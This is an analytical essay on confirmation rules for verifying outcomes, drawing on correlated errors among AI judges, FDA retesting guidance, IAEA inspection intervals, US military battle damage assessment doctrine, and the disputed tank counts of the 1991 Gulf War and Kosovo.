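It isn't obvious how to find a source with different blind spots. Hossain and colleagues got little extra information from a second copy of a judge trained with a different random seed, and judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from one company. Strong and weak models erred on different items, with an average correlation of only 0.07, so adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the panel's independent information. But the three-judge panel of strong models voted slightly more accurately than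 this mixed panel of eleven. Using a different kind of instrument doesn't guarantee different blind spots either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and found that their errors were correlated, though it covered only two models of the second type.

A checker can also make the same errors as whatever it checks. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), an AI judge overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer.

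IAEA inspections used to concentrate on nuclear material at the sites that states had declared. Any number of accurate measurements at those sites would have missed material elsewhere. In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states, the IAEA began to consider each state's nuclear activities as a whole.

Whoever writes a corroboration rule should therefore ask what could make both sources wrong at once, and test for it. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes they share. The inspectorate could do the same by pointing its camera and sensor at a few pumps it knows are working. Such experiments can't establish independence where the acceptable risk is tiny, as Butler and Finelli argued about programs that vote. Without evidence of independence, it is safer to give a second source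 little weight. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) does this by accumulating confidence from independent evidence but averaging it when the evidence is dependent, so a source that repeats another doesn't raise the total.

### Checking until something passes

Suppose the inspectorate buys a much better camera, which wrongly clears a working pump only 5 percent of the time. If a picture shows the shaft turning, the inspectorate looks again, and it stops as soon as a picture looks clear. With up to ten independent looks, the chance of a false clear is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Independence makes things worse here, because the chance would stay at 5 percent if all ten looks had the same blind spot.

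Waiting for fog to lift doesn't carry this risk if the picture is really too foggy to show a result. But an official who dislikes a picture of a turning shaft could declare it too foggy to use. If officials do that every time, all 200 working pumps eventually pass, and a confirmation leaves the risk at 20 percent, the same as before any checks. The rule should therefore define a usable picture in advance, for example by requiring that a number painted on the pump's casing be legible.

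Drug makers have faced the same temptation. A manufacturer tests samples from each batch and may not sell a batch that fails its specification. Inspectors from the FDA, the US drug regulator, found that some firms retested until they got a pass and then disregarded the failures. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls this "testing into compliance" and objects to it as unscientific.

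The guidance, which is not legally binding, sets out a procedure that would suit the inspectorate too. After a failed test, the firm first looks for a laboratory error, such as a spilled solution or a faulty instrument. If it finds clear evidence of one, the retest replaces the original result. If it finds none, it has no scientific basis for discarding the failure and must weigh it with all the other results. The firm must set the maximum number of retests in advance and may not change it in response to the results. The FDA also warns against using an average to hide a failure. If a drug should measure between 90 and 110 percent of its labeled strength, results of 80, 85 and 105 have a passing average of 90, but they show that something is wrong with the product or the test.

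A batch can sometimes be released even after it fails a test. The FDA describes a batch that first measures 89.5 percent and then measures between 98.8 and 99.1 percent in seven retests. The firm finds no laboratory error, but the production records are normal, the process has a good history and other tests agree with the retests. The FDA says the firm might reasonably release this batch after a full investigation.

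The pump example shows why several good results can outweigh a bad one, as long as the bad one is still counted. With a 30 percent miss rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, an alarm is 14 times as likely from a working pump as from a dead one, while a clear result is about a third as likely from a working pump as from a dead one. Three clear results therefore outweigh one alarm if the errors are independent.

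### The case for strict rules

Under an any-source rule, people can keep checking until something passes, even if they never repeat a check. If each of five sources has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a working pump, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one of them will. This can happen without dishonesty, because an official who badly wants the town to have its water back will tend to find the clear gauge reading persuasive and the odd noise from the sensor easy to explain. A designated-source rule prevents this by fixing which result counts before anyone knows the results.

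Designating a source also helps officials resist pressure. If the mayor calls every morning to ask why the intake is still shut, an inspector with a designated source can say that the picture hasn't come in yet, while one who may use any source has to defend a personal judgment. Giving the decision to someone with less at stake has a similar effect. The FDA has the firm's quality unit decide whether to release a batch, and the payment card industry requires companies to use an outside scanner.

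The risk of deception is probably the best reason for a strict rule. Under an any-source rule, a deceiver only has to fake the easiest source, and closing a valve is enough to produce a misleading reading on the flow gauge. The IAEA's glossary lists ways a state could hide a diversion of nuclear material, including falsifying records, tampering with seals or cameras, and obstructing inspectors. A rule that accepted the operator's own records as sufficient would be useless against falsified records.

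But some of the methods on the list would also work against a designated source. A state might borrow material from another facility during an inspection, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. When only one source counts, a deceiver knows exactly what to fake. A corroboration rule gives better protection, as long as the same person doesn't control both sources, because the deceiver has to fake both at once.

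All of these are reasons to choose the sources beforehand and keep them out of the control of anyone with a stake in the result, but they are weaker reasons for having no fallback. The inspectorate could write a fallback into its rule from the start, so that only the camera counts for the first three days and either source counts after that. This shortens the average wait only slightly, from 2.5 days to 2.3, but it cuts the share of jobs still open after a week from 2.8 percent to about 0.2 percent. The weaker source matters in only about one job in five. The gain is larger when foggy days cluster together or a guard hides the gap.

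Another option is to issue a provisional verdict early and a final one later, as the US military does with first damage reports based on a single source. This suits reversible decisions. After a provisional verdict, the inspectorate might let the standby crew go home while the town keeps its intake shut.

### How often to check again

After confirmation, the inspectorate may still need scheduled re-checks, because the operator could repair the pump. Their frequency depends mainly on the recovery time. If a new coupling takes two months to arrive, the tank will be empty before the pump can be repaired, so no re-check is necessary. If the operator can fit a spare overnight, even daily checks are too infrequent, and the inspectorate should confiscate the spare or padlock the breaker.

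In between, the inspectorate can calculate how often to look. Suppose a repair takes ten days and the inspectorate needs one day to send the crew back. It then has nine days to notice the repair. If each look has an independent 30 percent chance of missing a repair in progress, three looks will catch about 97 percent of repairs, so the inspectorate should look every three days. Each look has to be able to reveal a repair in progress, for example by showing a crate on the loading dock or a fitter at the pump. A picture of the shaft alone wouldn't be enough, because the shaft stays still until the pump is running again.

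Fog interferes with this schedule too. A scheduled re-check that falls on a foggy day leads to a forced re-check, and with the camera alone, 21.6 percent of three-day intervals would pass without a usable view. The operator can also work around a fixed timetable, which is one reason for short-notice random inspections like the IAEA's.

The IAEA bases its inspection intervals on estimates of conversion time, which is the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, 1 to 3 weeks for unirradiated compounds of either, 1 to 3 months for either in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for uranium of lower enrichment. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the agency's principle that the time available for detection should roughly match the conversion time.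 Longer detection times may be acceptable if the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared materials or activities.

The estimates cautiously assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear parts. They also leave out time for transport and final assembly. Even so, the inspection schedule is a poor match for metal. The inspection goal for unirradiated material of this kind is one month, so a state could finish converting it about three weeks before the next inspection.

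Card payment companies have a similar gap. They need a passing scan at least once every three months, but the PCI Security Standards Council cites figures showing that attackers exploited a quarter of 2023's high-risk vulnerabilities on the day of disclosure and another half within 19 days. The council therefore recommends scanning more often than its rule requires.

Scheduled re-checks can end when the capability can no longer return, or when its return would do no harm. The IAEA can end its safeguards on nuclear material once it determines that the material has been used up, has been diluted until it has no relevant nuclear use, or has become practicably irrecoverable. The town can end its re-checks once the contractors have emptied the tank.

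## How the US military grades evidence of damage

The US armed forces face the inspectorate's problem after every air strike, and they have a written rule for judging the evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2021), or CJCSI 3162.02A, is an instruction from the country's most senior officers. It covers battle damage assessment, collateral damage, how well the munitions worked, and whether to attack again. The edition of July 16, 2021 appears to be the latest, since it is the one on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Instructions* page and the Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) still teaches its method.

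### Physical damage, lost function and the wider system

The instruction divides battle damage assessment into three phases. Analysts start with physical damage, meaning how much of the target the attack broke, burned or knocked down. They often report it from a single source, such as one image or the video from an aircraft's weapon system, and they can use whichever source arrives first.

In the next phase, analysts assess functional damage. They use all available sources to estimate what the target can still do and how long it will take to recover. This takes longer because they have to collect and reconcile the sources. In the last phase, they assess how the damage to individual targets has affected the whole target system, such as an air-defense network or a supply line.

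The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) gives an example of how much the three assessments can differ. After an attack on a headquarters, the physical assessment finds structural damage to 40 percent of the building's west wing. The functional assessment finds that the wing held sensitive communications equipment, and that damage to this equipment has stopped all command activity. The system assessment finds that units near the front now have to use slower and more vulnerable communications, which makes their coordination much worse. Someone who saw only the physical assessment might think the attack had mostly failed.

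The phases exist because a full assessment takes too long. The Air Force guide accepts that this would be true "even in a perfect world", and matches the early reports to decisions that can't wait. The unit that made the attack gives a quick first estimate of physical damage, but this means the aircrew is judging its own work. The unit may also recommend an immediate re-attack before specialist analysts have seen the evidence.

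*Future Combat Assessment* (Whidden, 2000) describes the timetable that these reports had to fit. Air planners worked on a 72-hour cycle, with 48 hours to plan a day's missions and send out the orders, and 24 hours to fly them. If a damage report arrived on Monday morning, the first missions planned around it from the start would fly on Wednesday. Commanders could also redirect aircraft during the day's flying, and an initial damage report was an accepted reason to do so. A rough report within the hour could save two days, because a much better one that arrived on Monday evening might not change any missions until Wednesday or Thursday.

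Adding up the damage to individual targets is a poor way to assess a whole system. Suppose an air-defense network stops working only when all 20 of its sites are out of action, and analysts are 95 percent sure that each one is. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are out is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Losing a single target can also do widespread damage, as when the loss of one headquarters disrupts a whole sector.

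For attacks on supply lines, the Air Force guide recommends looking at what the enemy does afterwards. If the enemy switches to a longer route, the delay may count as success even if most of the trucks survive. The guide gives little weight to the number of flights made or bombs dropped, which shows only that the crews carried out their missions.

### What "confirmed" requires

Analysts grade each assessment as "confirmed" (at least 95 percent confidence), "probable" (50 to 94 percent) or "possible" (less than 50 percent). To call damage confirmed, they also need at least one objective source, and the conclusion can't depend on inference. For example, they could confirm that a bridge was destroyed from a clear image of it collapsed, but not from knowing that the type of bomb used nearly always destroys that type of bridge.

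One objective source can be enough for a "confirmed" grade, with no requirement for corroboration. The standard is closer to an any-source rule with a condition on quality, which avoids many forced re-checks. For example, if cloud blocks a satellite but a drone gets a clear view from below it, analysts can use the drone's picture without waiting for the satellite.

The ban on inference is easiest to satisfy for physical damage. In 1998 the U.S. Air Force described functional assessments as inferred from physical damage, so on a strict reading they could never be confirmed. Someone would have to observe the function stop to avoid the inference. Even then, a radar that has stopped transmitting may be broken, or its operators may have switched it off to protect it from the next missile, and another picture of the dish will not show which. A pump that is idle between runs poses the same difficulty.

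The middle grade, "probable," covers targets with anywhere from a 6 to a 50 percent chance of having survived. Suppose that wrongly writing off a target is four times as bad as attacking it again needlessly. By the earlier calculation, the commander should then attack again if the chance of survival is above 20 percent. This means moving on if analysts are 85 percent confident in the damage but attacking again if they are 70 percent confident, even though both assessments have the same grade. The commander therefore needs the analysts' percentage as well as the grade.

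The grades apply to targets of very different importance. It therefore makes more sense to treat them as descriptions of the evidence, and let the commander weigh the consequences of an error, than to assume the 95 percent standard means that wrongly confirming damage is always 19 times as bad as wrongly failing to confirm it.

### Bunkers and individuals

For some targets, one clear image is not enough to confirm damage. When a bomb penetrates a bunker, the only visible result may be a small hole in the roof, which shows that something went in but not that it exploded inside. The instruction requires analysts to prove an internal detonation with fused all-source data, which means combining different kinds of evidence into one judgment. For example, they might consider an image of the hole together with a heat reading from the ventilation shafts and an intercepted call for help.

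Fusion is useful when no single item of evidence can answer the question. Whidden says one of its main benefits is that it helps overcome the limits of individual collection systems. But it takes work. In 2000, according to Whidden, the services still ran their collection systems separately and combined the results mostly by hand.

For an individual, the instruction requires corroborated evidence of death. The standard is stricter because a person can leave a building minutes before the bomb arrives, and a collapsed building may hide whoever was inside. Associates may also falsely announce a death to stop the search, or deny a real one to keep up morale. A second report helps if it comes from someone with separate knowledge, but it would add very little if both reports trace back to the same funeral notice, because any error in the notice would affect both.

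Fusion combines evidence for different steps in one argument. The hole in the roof supports the claim that the bomb entered, and the heat reading supports the claim that it then exploded, so losing either leaves a gap. Corroboration uses separate evidence for the same claim, such as two witnesses to a death, to guard against either source being wrong. Both require analysts to wait for more than one piece of evidence, so the bunker and the individual are likely to produce more forced re-checks than the bridge. These re-checks are useful provided that each could supply the missing piece, which a tenth photograph of the same hole could not.

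### The generator and its backups

The instruction distinguishes physical from functional damage with the example of a generator that analysts confirm was destroyed in an attack. The facility has suffered a total functional loss if it has no backup, but only light functional damage if it has two backup generators. The physical damage is the same in both cases, and analysts can be equally sure of it.

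Analysts can therefore be more confident about physical damage than about loss of function. Suppose they are 97 percent sure that the generator is destroyed and, separately, 80 percent sure that there is no backup. Their confidence that the facility has lost power is then 0.97 × 0.80, or about 78 percent. If better pictures made them certain about the generator, the figure would rise only to 80 percent. To raise it further, they need evidence about backups, perhaps from building plans, fuel deliveries or lights in the windows the following night.

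They could have gathered much of this before the attack. For example, a record from before the strike showing that the facility had three generators may be more useful afterwards than any number of pictures of the crater. Whidden wanted planners to decide in advance what information an assessment would need, who would need it and when, where analysts would process it, and which sources could provide it in time.

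### How long the damage lasts

A functional assessment also includes the recovery time. The instruction distinguishes components in series, where the target needs every one, from components in parallel, where one can substitute for another.

Suppose a radar site needs its antenna, power supply and data link. An attack damages all three, and the repairs would take 21, 10 and 3 days. Because the components are in series, the site stays out of action until the last repair is finished. That takes 21 days if three teams work at once, or 34 days if one team does the repairs in turn. Now suppose the attack instead damages three generators with the same repair times, and any one of them can run the site. The site is back in action after 3 days, when the quickest repair is done.

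When three teams are available, an attacker can keep the series site out of action for longer only by delaying the 21-day repair. Hitting the data link again and extending its repair from 3 days to 12 would not prolong the outage. At the site with parallel generators, the attacker can prolong the outage only by hitting the generator with the 3-day repair. Even if that generator becomes irreparable, the site recovers after 10 days instead of 3.

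Spare capacity makes the estimate less certain. A U.S. Air Force guide told analysts to ask whether the enemy "can and will" compensate with a substitute. These are separate questions, because an army may have a spare radar in a warehouse but prefer to keep it for another site. The guide also lists repair materials, reserves and the enemy's rate of supply among the factors that affect recovery, and none of these would be visible in a photograph of the target.

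Data can be even easier to replace than machinery. The instruction distinguishes deleted data from destroyed data because copies of deleted data may exist elsewhere. After someone erases a file from an enemy's server, an empty folder is good evidence of deletion, but another office with a copy may be able to send it back within minutes. To show that the data are destroyed, analysts have to consider backups, other machines and anyone who might have saved the file. Checking the folder every hour would reveal a restored file, but not a copy that nobody had yet restored.

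### Estimating damage without seeing it

When nobody can observe the target, or the observation would come too late to be useful, the instruction allows an estimated damage assessment. Analysts calculate what the attack probably did, based on how reliably the weapon works.

A simple version multiplies together the chance that each step succeeds. Suppose a bomb has a 90 percent chance of hitting its aim point, a 95 percent chance of exploding properly if it does, and an 88 percent chance of causing the intended damage if it explodes there. The chance of success is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.88, or about 75 percent.

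The services have long collected figures for calculations like this. According to the Air Force guide, the Joint Chiefs asked the services in December 1963 for a joint manual on the effectiveness of non-nuclear air-dropped weapons, so that a planner in the Pentagon and one on an aircraft carrier would reach essentially the same conclusion about a given bomb and a given radar. Keeping the figures accurate depends on comparing each weapon's expected performance with its actual performance. According to the guide, people overlook this part of combat assessment most often in wartime.

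Partial observations can improve an estimate. The 1998 guide proposed a "bomb impact assessment" that would determine whether the bomb hit its intended point, whether it detonated with full force and whether its fuze worked. In the example above, sensor data showing all three would raise the estimated chance of success from 75 to 88 percent without anyone having seen the target. The damage itself would still be inferred from past performance, so it would remain unconfirmed.

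An estimate can also mislead when whatever prevented the observation affected the strike too. Thick cloud can hide a target from a camera and also interfere with a laser-guided bomb. If analysts use an average hit rate from clear days whenever cloud blocks their view, they will overestimate the damage. They need the hit rate for cloudy days, if anyone has recorded it. Similarly, dropping more bombs helps less when one error can affect all of them. Three bombs with independent 75 percent chances of destroying a target leave it a 1.6 percent chance of surviving, but if the planners gave all three the coordinates of the wrong building, the target is certain to survive.

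Under the instruction, a commander may accept an estimate for infrastructure but refuse one for weapons of mass destruction. The earlier calculation shows why that is reasonable. For a road bridge, wrongly assuming success may be about as bad as bombing it again for nothing. The commander can accept any chance of survival below 50 percent, so the estimated 25 percent is low enough. For a store of nerve agent, a false confirmation might be 99 times as bad as a needless repeat, which lowers the limit to 1 percent. The chance of survival would exceed that limit even after the three independent bombs, so someone has to observe the store or attack it again.

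### A "possible" that means 75 percent

The instruction's example of an estimated assessment is labeled "possible", even though it gives a 75 percent probability of damage. On the ordinary scale, 75 percent is "probable", and "possible" means less than 50 percent. The label for an estimate therefore depends on the kind of evidence rather than the probability.

One reason to mark such estimates down is that the 75 percent describes how the weapon usually performs, and nobody has any evidence about this particular target. A "probable" based on a blurred photograph is at least based on an observation of the right building. If an analyst gave both the same label, the commander couldn't tell from it that one of them involved no observation.

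But a commander who sees only the label "possible" will assume that the target probably survived, when its estimated chance of survival is just 25 percent. If a needless re-attack is as bad as leaving a surviving target alone, this commander will order a re-attack even though its expected harm is three times that of holding off. Reporting the probability and the kind of evidence separately would be clearer, for example as "75 percent, estimated, no observation".

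The estimate is also a good starting point for later observations, just as the crews' past record served as one for the pump. If the check were as good as the inspectorate's first one, two independent clear results would lower the chance of survival from 25 percent to 2.9 percent.

### Whether to attack again

The assessment ends with a recommendation to the commander on whether to attack again. The instruction provides four standard recommendations, so analysts don't have to answer yes or no in every case. This matters most when evidence is missing, for example because cloud covers the target, and it may be sensible to look again or use an estimate.

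In the 1998 guide, the U.S. Air Force gave three reasons for a restrike: to inflict more damage, to delay the enemy's recovery, or to hit a target that the first attack missed. Delaying recovery can justify bombing a target that analysts have already confirmed is out of action. For example, a runway that engineers can repair overnight may need a new attack every day.

When an attack has failed, the analysts also have to find out why before they recommend another. Whidden explains that re-attack recommendations follow from both the damage assessment and the study of how the munitions performed, and are meant to fix the problems found there. If the bomb exploded on the roof because the crew set its fuze wrongly, a second bomb with the same setting will probably do the same. The earlier cost calculation assumed that a repeat always works, which is a bad assumption when nobody knows why the first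 attack failed.

The Air Force guide also notes that damage is harder to analyze when several strikes hit a target before anyone has reported on the first, so it asks analysts to keep a history of strikes. Suppose the first bomb worked, a second followed an hour later, and the only picture was taken the next morning. The picture shows a destroyed target, but nobody can tell from it that the second attack was unnecessary. An air force that works this way will tend to underestimate its weapons and keep using too many of them.

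The instruction warns against re-attacking merely to achieve a sense of destruction, which can be tempting because a destroyed building is more reassuring than one still standing. In the Air Force's headquarters example, most of the west wing had no structural damage, although the staff inside could no longer command anyone. Flattening the rest would have made the damage more obvious in photographs, but it would have sent another crew over a target that had already stopped functioning as a headquarters.

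## Confirming damage in Iraq, Kosovo and Iran

When the United States and its allies began bombing Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait in January 1991, the officers who had to judge the results had no equivalent of today's instruction. The Roanoke Times' *Report Says Air Attack Successes Overstated* (1993) quotes a House Armed Services Committee finding that there was "no book, no doctrine" for the job.

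The officers had to work out a rule during the war, and the decision to send in ground troops depended on it. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the allied forces as head of US Central Command, expected air attacks to cut the Iraqi army to about half its strength first. Planners measured this strength in tanks, armored personnel carriers and artillery pieces, so someone had to count how many were left (Frostic, 1994, *Air Campaign Against the Iraqi Army in the Kuwaiti Theater of Operations*).

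### How the Army counted tanks

Central Command gave the job of confirming damage to its Army and Marine components, whose troops would have to fight whatever survived. But the Air Force had most of the means of checking, and the two sides often disagreed about the results.

The Army at first used something close to a designated-source rule. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it counted only reports from pilots of the A-10, a slow aircraft built to attack tanks. On January 29, after almost two weeks of bombing, the Army's commander in the theater put the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, at 99 percent of its strength. The Army's count left out any damage from the 4,500 missions that F-16 fighters had flown against the same forces by then, and from another 360 flown by B-52 bombers.

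The Army's rule was probably only part of the reason for the 99 percent. It left out a great deal of bombing, but that bombing may not have destroyed many tanks. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, who directed the planning of the air campaign, had seen the pilots' reports and cockpit video, and he thought the bombing itself was inadequate. Andrews (1998), in *Airpower against an Army*, also says that the first F-16 and B-52 attacks on the Guard achieved little. The F-16s were dropping unguided bombs from high altitude. A tank is less than 40 feet long, and Frostic calculates that even if everything went right, half of those bombs would land more than 90 to 140 feet from the aiming point.

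On February 5 the Air Force tried a more accurate method, in which F-111F bombers used infrared sensors to find individual tanks at night and hit them with laser-guided bombs. The commander who flew the first of these missions reported seven hits out of eight. The aircraft also recorded video, but the Army agreed to count the results only after film of exploding tanks and several days of pressure.

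The Army estimated that the Guard was at 84 percent of its strength on February 6 and 66 percent on the eve of the ground attack. The bombing had become more effective, but the Army was also accepting more kinds of evidence, so the drop overstates how much the destruction sped up.

The Army eventually credited one-third of A-10 kills and half of F-111F kills. Frostic gives two accounts of these discounts. In one, they applied to pilots' claims, and kills confirmed by photographs or an Army liaison officer counted in full. In the other, they applied even to kills the liaison officer had verified. F-16s got no credit, though they flew more missions against the Iraqi army than any other aircraft. Their recorders showed the moment of release but usually not where the bomb landed.

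Army intelligence officers began the war by accepting 75 percent of A-10 pilots' damage claims, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways*. CIA officials with access to satellite photographs complained that the claims were far too high, and by the end of the war the Army accepted only a third. The pilots claimed 987 tanks over the whole campaign. Accepting 75 percent of those claims gives 740 destroyed tanks, and accepting a third gives 329. The difference of 411 is about 8 percent of all the tanks Iraq had in the theater.

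A flat discount can produce the right total if someone knows how often pilots are wrong, but in 1991 nobody did. The ground commanders also needed to know which tanks survived and which divisions they belonged to, and a discount can't show that.

Pilots' mistakes were understandable. They mostly attacked from above 10,000 feet, where a tank could look like a personnel carrier and a truck in a bunker could look like either. Often they couldn't tell whether another pilot had already destroyed the vehicle. If one tank in five in an area is already destroyed and pilots pick targets at random, one attack in five needlessly repeats an earlier one. If the pilot reports that attack as a kill, the Army counts the same tank twice.

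Some crews found ways to check targets before they attacked. A-10 pilots fired their cannon into dug-in positions that might hold vehicles. Flashes indicated an armored vehicle, an explosion indicated a truck, and an empty position produced neither. From February 4, F-16 pilots known as Killer Scouts flew over the same areas every day and directed other aircraft to targets. They got to know the ground, which made it easier to notice changes and report damage accurately.

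The count of destroyed tanks could go down. On February 3, Central Command's intelligence officers put the losses of the Guard's Tawakalna Division at 138 of its 222 tanks. The Army's tally of February 23 was only 112 for the same division. Destroyed tanks can't return to service, so the likeliest explanation is that the officers had changed their minds about what counted as a loss.

### What the photographs missed

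Intelligence agencies in Washington also tracked Iraqi losses, using satellites and airborne sensors, and counted far fewer. On February 15, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) put the destruction of the Tawakalna Division at two-thirds of the Army's figure. On February 21, the CIA told President Bush that it could validate only one-eighth of the kills the Army reported. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA’s Iraqi Damage Estimate Is Lower* reported that the CIA put losses at 10 to 15 percent of Iraq's tanks and artillery in Kuwait, compared with the Pentagon's 35 percent.

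Unlike the pilots' reports, the photographs could understate the damage, because a modern guided weapon can destroy the inside of a tank and leave only a small hole in the armor. In The Dupuy Institute's *A story about planning for Desert Storm (1991)* (2022), someone who worked on the DIA's assessments recalls that the agency could not see such a hole with the means it had. A former Air Force pilot himself, he thought a pilot who had just come through enemy fire was the last person to ask about the damage. By his account, Central Command's formula heavily discounted F-16 claims but accepted A-10 claims almost without question.

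Pilots may report kills that never happened because they saw a flash, and analysts may miss real kills because a destroyed vehicle can still look intact in a photograph. Both sides could therefore have presented the pilots' claims as a rough upper limit and the count from photographs as a rough lower limit. The CIA's one-eighth was a lower limit of this kind, because its inability to validate the other seven-eighths did not show that those vehicles still worked.

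After the war, investigators for the House committee checked the Army's count for three Republican Guard divisions. Frostic gives the underlying figures:

| Division | Tanks at the start | Tanks the Army counted as destroyed by February 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Medina | 312 | 178 |
| Hammurabi | 312 | 98 |
| Tawakalna | 222 | 112 |
| Total | 846 | 388 |

Using extensive photographs from U-2 spy planes, the investigators found that the figure of 388 tanks was too high by at least 100 percent and perhaps by 134 percent. The real number was therefore between 166 and 194, so these divisions had lost about 20 to 23 percent of their tanks to air attack, rather than the 46 percent the Army thought.

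If the Army overcounted by as much everywhere, its theater total of 1,772 destroyed tanks would fall to between about 760 and 890, or 15 to 18 percent of the 4,922 Iraq started with. This is much closer to the CIA's estimate than to the Pentagon's. But the three divisions may not have been typical, and the post-war check also relied on photographs, so it could have missed some of the same small holes the agencies missed during the war. The Army almost certainly counted too many tanks, but how many too many is less certain than the House figures imply.

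The Army had good reason to be careful, since counting a working tank as destroyed would put its own soldiers at risk. It cut the pilots' claims heavily but still ended up with about twice the right number. To get an accurate count, it needed to know how often the claims were wrong.

### The decision to attack

The ground attack began on February 24. According to the Army's tally from the day before, Iraqi forces across the theater still had 63 percent of their tanks, personnel carriers and artillery. They were still above half strength even by this tally, which overstated their losses.

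The figures varied widely around that average, though. In the Army's sector, the front-line divisions had 33 percent of their equipment left, the armored reserves behind them 55 percent and the Republican Guard 66 percent. In the Marines' sector, the figure was 78 percent. By its own count, the Army had therefore reached its target where its troops first had to break through. If its count of destroyed equipment was also double the true figure, the front-line divisions still had about two-thirds of their equipment left.

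This was a false confirmation on a large scale, but it did little harm. The allies had planned for a two-week ground campaign, and it took less than four days. Frostic puts the number of allied personnel killed in action at 78. The Christian Science Monitor pointed out that American firepower was so much greater that the surviving tanks made no difference, and that the margin for error could be far smaller in a place like Bosnia.

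The tank count also missed much of the functional damage. Iraqi crews learned that tanks blew up at night and began sleeping away from them. One prisoner said his tank had been his friend in the war with Iran, because he could sleep in it, but had become his enemy in this one. Perhaps half the Iraqi troops in the theater deserted. A tank with no crew can't fight, but it looks intact in a photograph, and the Army's rules classed it as surviving. Besides exaggerating how many tanks the bombing had destroyed, the Army had no way to count those whose crews the bombing had driven away.

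### Late assessments and needless strikes

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, examines what happened when damage assessments came late or not at all, whereas the tank dispute was about errors in the count. GAO concentrated on strategic targets such as command posts, power stations and weapons plants because these had the best damage reports. It matched the strike records for each target with the DIA's most complete assessments of the results.

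GAO concluded that a lack of timely damage assessments and the poor accuracy of high-altitude bombing led to unnecessary restrikes. These raised costs, made the campaign less effective and put pilots in more danger. On average, the allies dropped 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs on each target that analysts judged successfully destroyed. Unnecessary restrikes with guided weapons were expensive because these weapons made up only 8 percent of the total tonnage but 84 percent of the cost.

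The 55 tons do not measure how much bombing was needless, because GAO also attributes the large tonnages to inaccuracy, and a target that several bombs have missed still needs another. GAO also could not determine which strikes had done the damage, because analysts looked at most targets only occasionally, usually after several kinds of aircraft had attacked them.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Hails Gulf Victory but Admits Lapses*, air strikes on Iraq's power stations destroyed far more generating capacity than the planners had intended, partly because of poor damage assessment. Needless repeat strikes wasted bombs and put aircrews in danger, and they also destroyed generating capacity that civilians needed.

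By February the allies were flying up to 1,400 missions a day over the Iraqi army, and at least one senior air commander argued that assessing them all properly would have taken enormous resources. That argument is reasonable for cheap bombs aimed at a large army in open desert, where hitting a destroyed truck again costs little. It is much less persuasive for strikes on power stations, or for weapons that the United States could not quickly replace.

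The Pentagon told GAO that it had improved its training, doctrine and report distribution since the war. It acknowledged that assessments were still slower and less accurate than they should be, and that it needed better ways to judge functional damage. GAO advised it to consider the actual speed of damage assessment when deciding how many guided weapons to buy. An air force is likely to need more weapons if it can't find out whether the ones it has already used worked.

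### The weapons sites that nobody had listed

The 1991 air campaign aimed in part to destroy Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a fuller version of the same study, says that 16 of 21 listed sites (76 percent) had been destroyed, according to wartime assessments.

The list was incomplete. By August 1996, the CIA suspected that 34 sites had had some connection with chemical weapons alone. Even if all 16 destroyed sites were among those 34, the bombing would have destroyed fewer than half of them. By then, United Nations inspectors, who began work in Iraq after the cease-fire, had inspected more than 60 locations for chemical weapons.

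GAO gives three reasons for the gap. Planners classified each site by its main activity, so an air base with a single bunker full of chemical shells was listed as an air base. Agencies also classified the same sites differently. And some sites had not been identified by any intelligence agency.

The inspectors found evidence that chemical or biological weapons had been present during the campaign at only three sites: Khamisiyah, Muhammadiyat and Al Muthanna. Khamisiyah was not on the list of 21, so the 76 percent figure does not cover it. In March 1991, American soldiers blew up ammunition bunkers there without knowing that some contained rockets filled with nerve agent. The inspectors first arrived there in October.

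At the other two sites, the inspectors found evidence that the bombing itself had released chemicals. Both were in remote areas west of Baghdad, more than 400 kilometers from the Saudi border and the nearest allied base.

Analysts could have been right about all 16 sites and still wrong about whether Iraq had lost its weapons. A destroyed building shows that a removal worked at that site, but a claim about a whole weapons program also depends on how complete the list of sites is. Establishing that requires separate evidence, such as documents, interviews and inspections of places that seemed unimportant.

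The 16 strikes may still have been useful even though the inspectors found so few weapons, because a laboratory or factory can matter to a weapons program without storing any finished weapons. But the number of wrecked buildings was a poor guide to how many weapons Iraq had left.

### Counting wrecks in Kosovo

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days to drive them out of Kosovo. When the bombing stopped in June, US officials claimed it had destroyed about 120 tanks, 220 armored personnel carriers and as many as 450 artillery pieces and mortars. NATO troops were about to enter the province, so the military had a rare chance to inspect the damage on the ground itself.

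A survey team visited places where pilots had reported hits and compared what it found with cockpit video, aerial photographs and interviews with the aircrews. The team could still count a hit when the vehicle was missing if other evidence supported the pilot's report. In September, NATO announced 93 successful strikes on tanks, 153 on personnel carriers and 389 on artillery pieces and mortars.

In May 2000, Newsweek reported that an earlier Air Force document had given much lower figures of 14 tanks, 18 personnel carriers and 20 artillery pieces. NATO and the Pentagon stood by the larger numbers. They argued that the lower figures covered only the wreckage the team had found, and that the Yugoslav army had taken other damaged vehicles with it.

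Much of the dispute was about what should count as evidence. A tally of wrecks alone misses vehicles that the owner has towed away, and it may miss more of them the later the survey takes place. A tally that also accepts video can include near misses, vehicles that soon returned to service, and decoys that Yugoslav forces had built to attract bombs. The two figures for tanks differ by a factor of more than six, and the true number probably lies between them.

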